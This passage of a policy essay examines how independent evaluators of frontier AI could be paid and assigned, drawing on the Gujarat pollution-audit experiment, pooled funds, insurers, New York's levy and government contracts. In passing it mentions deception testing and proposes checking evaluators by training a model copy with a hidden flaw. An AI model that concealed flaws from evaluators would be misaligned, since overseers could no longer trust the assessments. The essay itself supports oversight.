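Random assignment is harder in AI because evaluators are few and specialised. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample, and they all took the same kinds of readings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that the specialised groups that evaluate frontier AI safety probably have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo had 15 to 20. Apollo mostly tests for deception, for example, while SecureBio assesses biological risks.

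Suppose five groups could test a model for deception. If two are excluded because they employ people who recently left the company, and a third is busy, the administrator draws lots between the remaining two. A lottery adds little with so few candidates, but taking the choice away from the company would still help.

Repeat checks would work for some AI evaluations. A second evaluator could rerun a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, provided the company kept the same version available. METR's judgment that AI caused roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration would be much harder to check, because the second evaluator would need the same confidential records and might reasonably interpret them differently. In such cases, an accuracy bonus that rewarded agreement with the second evaluator would penalise a first evaluator who found a problem the second had missed.

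Another way to check evaluators is to hide something for them to find. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a shorter report on the experiment, discusses a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer might secretly add $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat this would have meant asking plants to pollute more. An AI company could do it more safely by training a copy of a model to have a hidden flaw and giving it to several evaluators to test.

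The Gujarat scheme was also legally enforceable. If a plant failed to submit an audit, the regulator could close it or cut off its electricity and water, and the regulator penalised heavy polluters fairly often. AI companies, by contrast, mostly choose whether to give an evaluator access, and a bad report usually has no legal consequences.

In a second part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues had some plants inspected about twice as often. The regulator sent those plants more citations and warnings, but not significantly more of the costly penalties. In their preliminary analysis, the researchers found no significant fall in pollution. More independent AI evaluations might also change little if a company can ignore them without consequence.

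### The case for moving away from company payment

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, and several other authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain from more money for evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues agree with AEF-1 that payment should not depend on the findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. They wanted research on other payment models to begin urgently and make progress by the end of 2026. As of late 2026, companies still generally choose the evaluators who see their confidential systems.

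The paper also considers limits on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its income from frontier AI companies would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and ten for a 10% limit. There may not be that many frontier companies willing to pay, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Evaluators could also take on other kinds of clients.

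Insurers could pay the evaluator instead. Brundage and colleagues think this idea deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of them work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea. The insurer would choose the evaluator and could replace it, although the AI company could still choose an undemanding insurer.

An insurer also cares mainly about the losses it would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Its incentives are therefore weakest for the largest disasters, which are the ones that worry AI safety groups most.

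Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any single model, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

### A pool that companies pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a pool. Santeri Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie at SaferAI, both of which rate AI companies.

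Leading AI companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Koivula and Tlaie put this at $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company. Those figures imply that the estimate is per company, so five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million. Philanthropists could add to the fund.

The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate evaluators so that none spent too long with one company. Auditors in Gujarat falsified their reports despite a rotation rule, but the plants they audited chose each new auditor. The proposal does not specify who could dismiss an evaluator partway through an assessment. This is a serious gap, because a company should not be able to have an evaluator dismissed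 by complaining to the fund.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The four companies, several foundations and Jaan Tallinn contributed just over $10 million to that fund, and the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum has managed the money directly since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Control of an independently run fund can thus shift back to industry. Koivula and Tlaie published their proposal in July 2025 and cited the original arrangement with Meridian as a precedent.

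The fund's independence depended on one outside organisation, and when that organisation closed, the forum, which is the companies' own association, took its place. There is no sign that the forum did so to influence grants, but a pool meant to pay for scrutiny of those companies would need a rule about who takes over if the administrator closes.

The existing fund also pays for research projects rather than assessments of particular companies. Its latest grants, in December 2025, totaled more than $5 million and went to 11 groups, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo, generally refuses grants from companies it evaluates, so it presumably considers pooled money different.

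The proposal also differs greatly from the forum's description of its members' practices. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum writes that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Companies would have to give up that discretion. No company has to join a voluntary pool, and one that disliked the fund's choice of evaluators could stop contributing.

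### A levy run by a regulator

Companies cannot opt out of a levy. New York will start one on January 1, 2027, under its amended RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier AI. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue will have to pay a proportional share of the running costs of a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state can recover unpaid contributions.

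The levy will pay for the regulator's office, not outside evaluators. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far those evaluators were involved, but the rules DWT describes leave the choice of evaluator to them. New York could copy Gujarat more closely by adding the cost of evaluations to the levy and letting the office assign the evaluators. The office could then also decide who may dismiss them, and a company's bill would not depend on what an evaluator found.

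Political opposition is the main threat. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the administration has called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. DWT thinks New York's law could be a prime target. If a court struck down the law, the levy would presumably end, and any evaluator that depended on it would lose that income.

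### Government grants and contracts

Governments can also pay evaluators from general taxation. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's supporters. Officials decide what to pay for and whether to keep paying, so no AI company can cancel either arrangement.

The European contract pays METR for technical advice to a regulator, but METR still needs a company's permission to see its confidential records. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further by requiring companies that sign it to undergo independent outside evaluations. But signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues note that the requirement depends on whether a company can find a qualified evaluator. A company could therefore go without an outside evaluation because qualified evaluators are scarce.

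Public money comes with political pressure. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country might not want to fund embarrassing reports about them, and one that wants light regulation might not renew a contract with an evaluator whose findings support stricter rules. A government could also welcome harsh findings about foreign companies. None of this appears to have happened to METR, which could probably survive losing either source of public money.

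Governments also run evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less. They also found that governments seldom publish much about their assessments, although Britain publishes more than most. A government evaluator could be completely independent of the companies and still tell the public little about what it found.

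### Donors without AI holdings

If an evaluator had a broad base of donors, no single donor could punish it for a report by withdrawing support. The evaluator would choose its own work, and only its board could dismiss its staff, but companies would still control what it could access.

Most large donors have some AI holdings. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI companies are in stock indices, so anyone with an ordinary index fund probably owns a little of them. A foundation with 3% of its assets in AI shares has a much weaker conflict of interest than one with 60%, so a sensible rule would exclude donors whose wealth depends heavily on AI, not everyone who owns any AI shares.

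Even under that looser rule, the known sums are small. DAIR's founding grants totaled about a tenth of a single Coefficient Giving grant to Redwood. To raise $15 million a year from $1,000 donations, an evaluator would need 15,000 donors every year.

### What the evaluations would cost

A rough example shows how far each funding source could go. Suppose five companies each hosted four evaluators all year, and each evaluator sent six people to each company, as Apollo is doing at OpenAI for four months. At $500,000 per person a year, including pay, computing and overheads, the 120 people needed would cost $60 million a year. The cost per person is a guess, and heavy testing without free tokens could push it much higher.

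| Source | Money | Share of the $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund, with five companies | $50 million to $250 million a year | 83% to 417% |
| A public budget the size of the UK institute's | £66 million a year, very roughly $90 million | About 150% |
| AI Safety Fund's December 2025 grants | Just over $5 million, once | About 8% |
| DAIR's founding grants | $3.7 million, for several years | About 6% |

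If a levy split the cost equally among the five companies, each would pay $12 million a year. That would be 2.4% of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold, but trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI. A levy proportional to revenue would be easier on smaller companies.

The companies or a government could therefore pay for this much scrutiny fairly easily, while donors without large AI holdings probably could not. Finding the people would be harder, because the 120 evaluators would be a large part of a field with a few hundred staff. At the top estimate, the AI Assessment Fund would pay for 500 people at $500,000 each. Without new recruits, evaluation groups might spend much of the extra money bidding for each other's staff.

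Computer security would be a good place to try random assignment first. Companies already hire outside firms to attempt break-ins and check their defences, and Brundage and colleagues describe the market for these services as mature. A regulator could assign one of those firms to test how well an AI company protects its models from theft, at a fixed price, and have a second firm repeat some of the tests.
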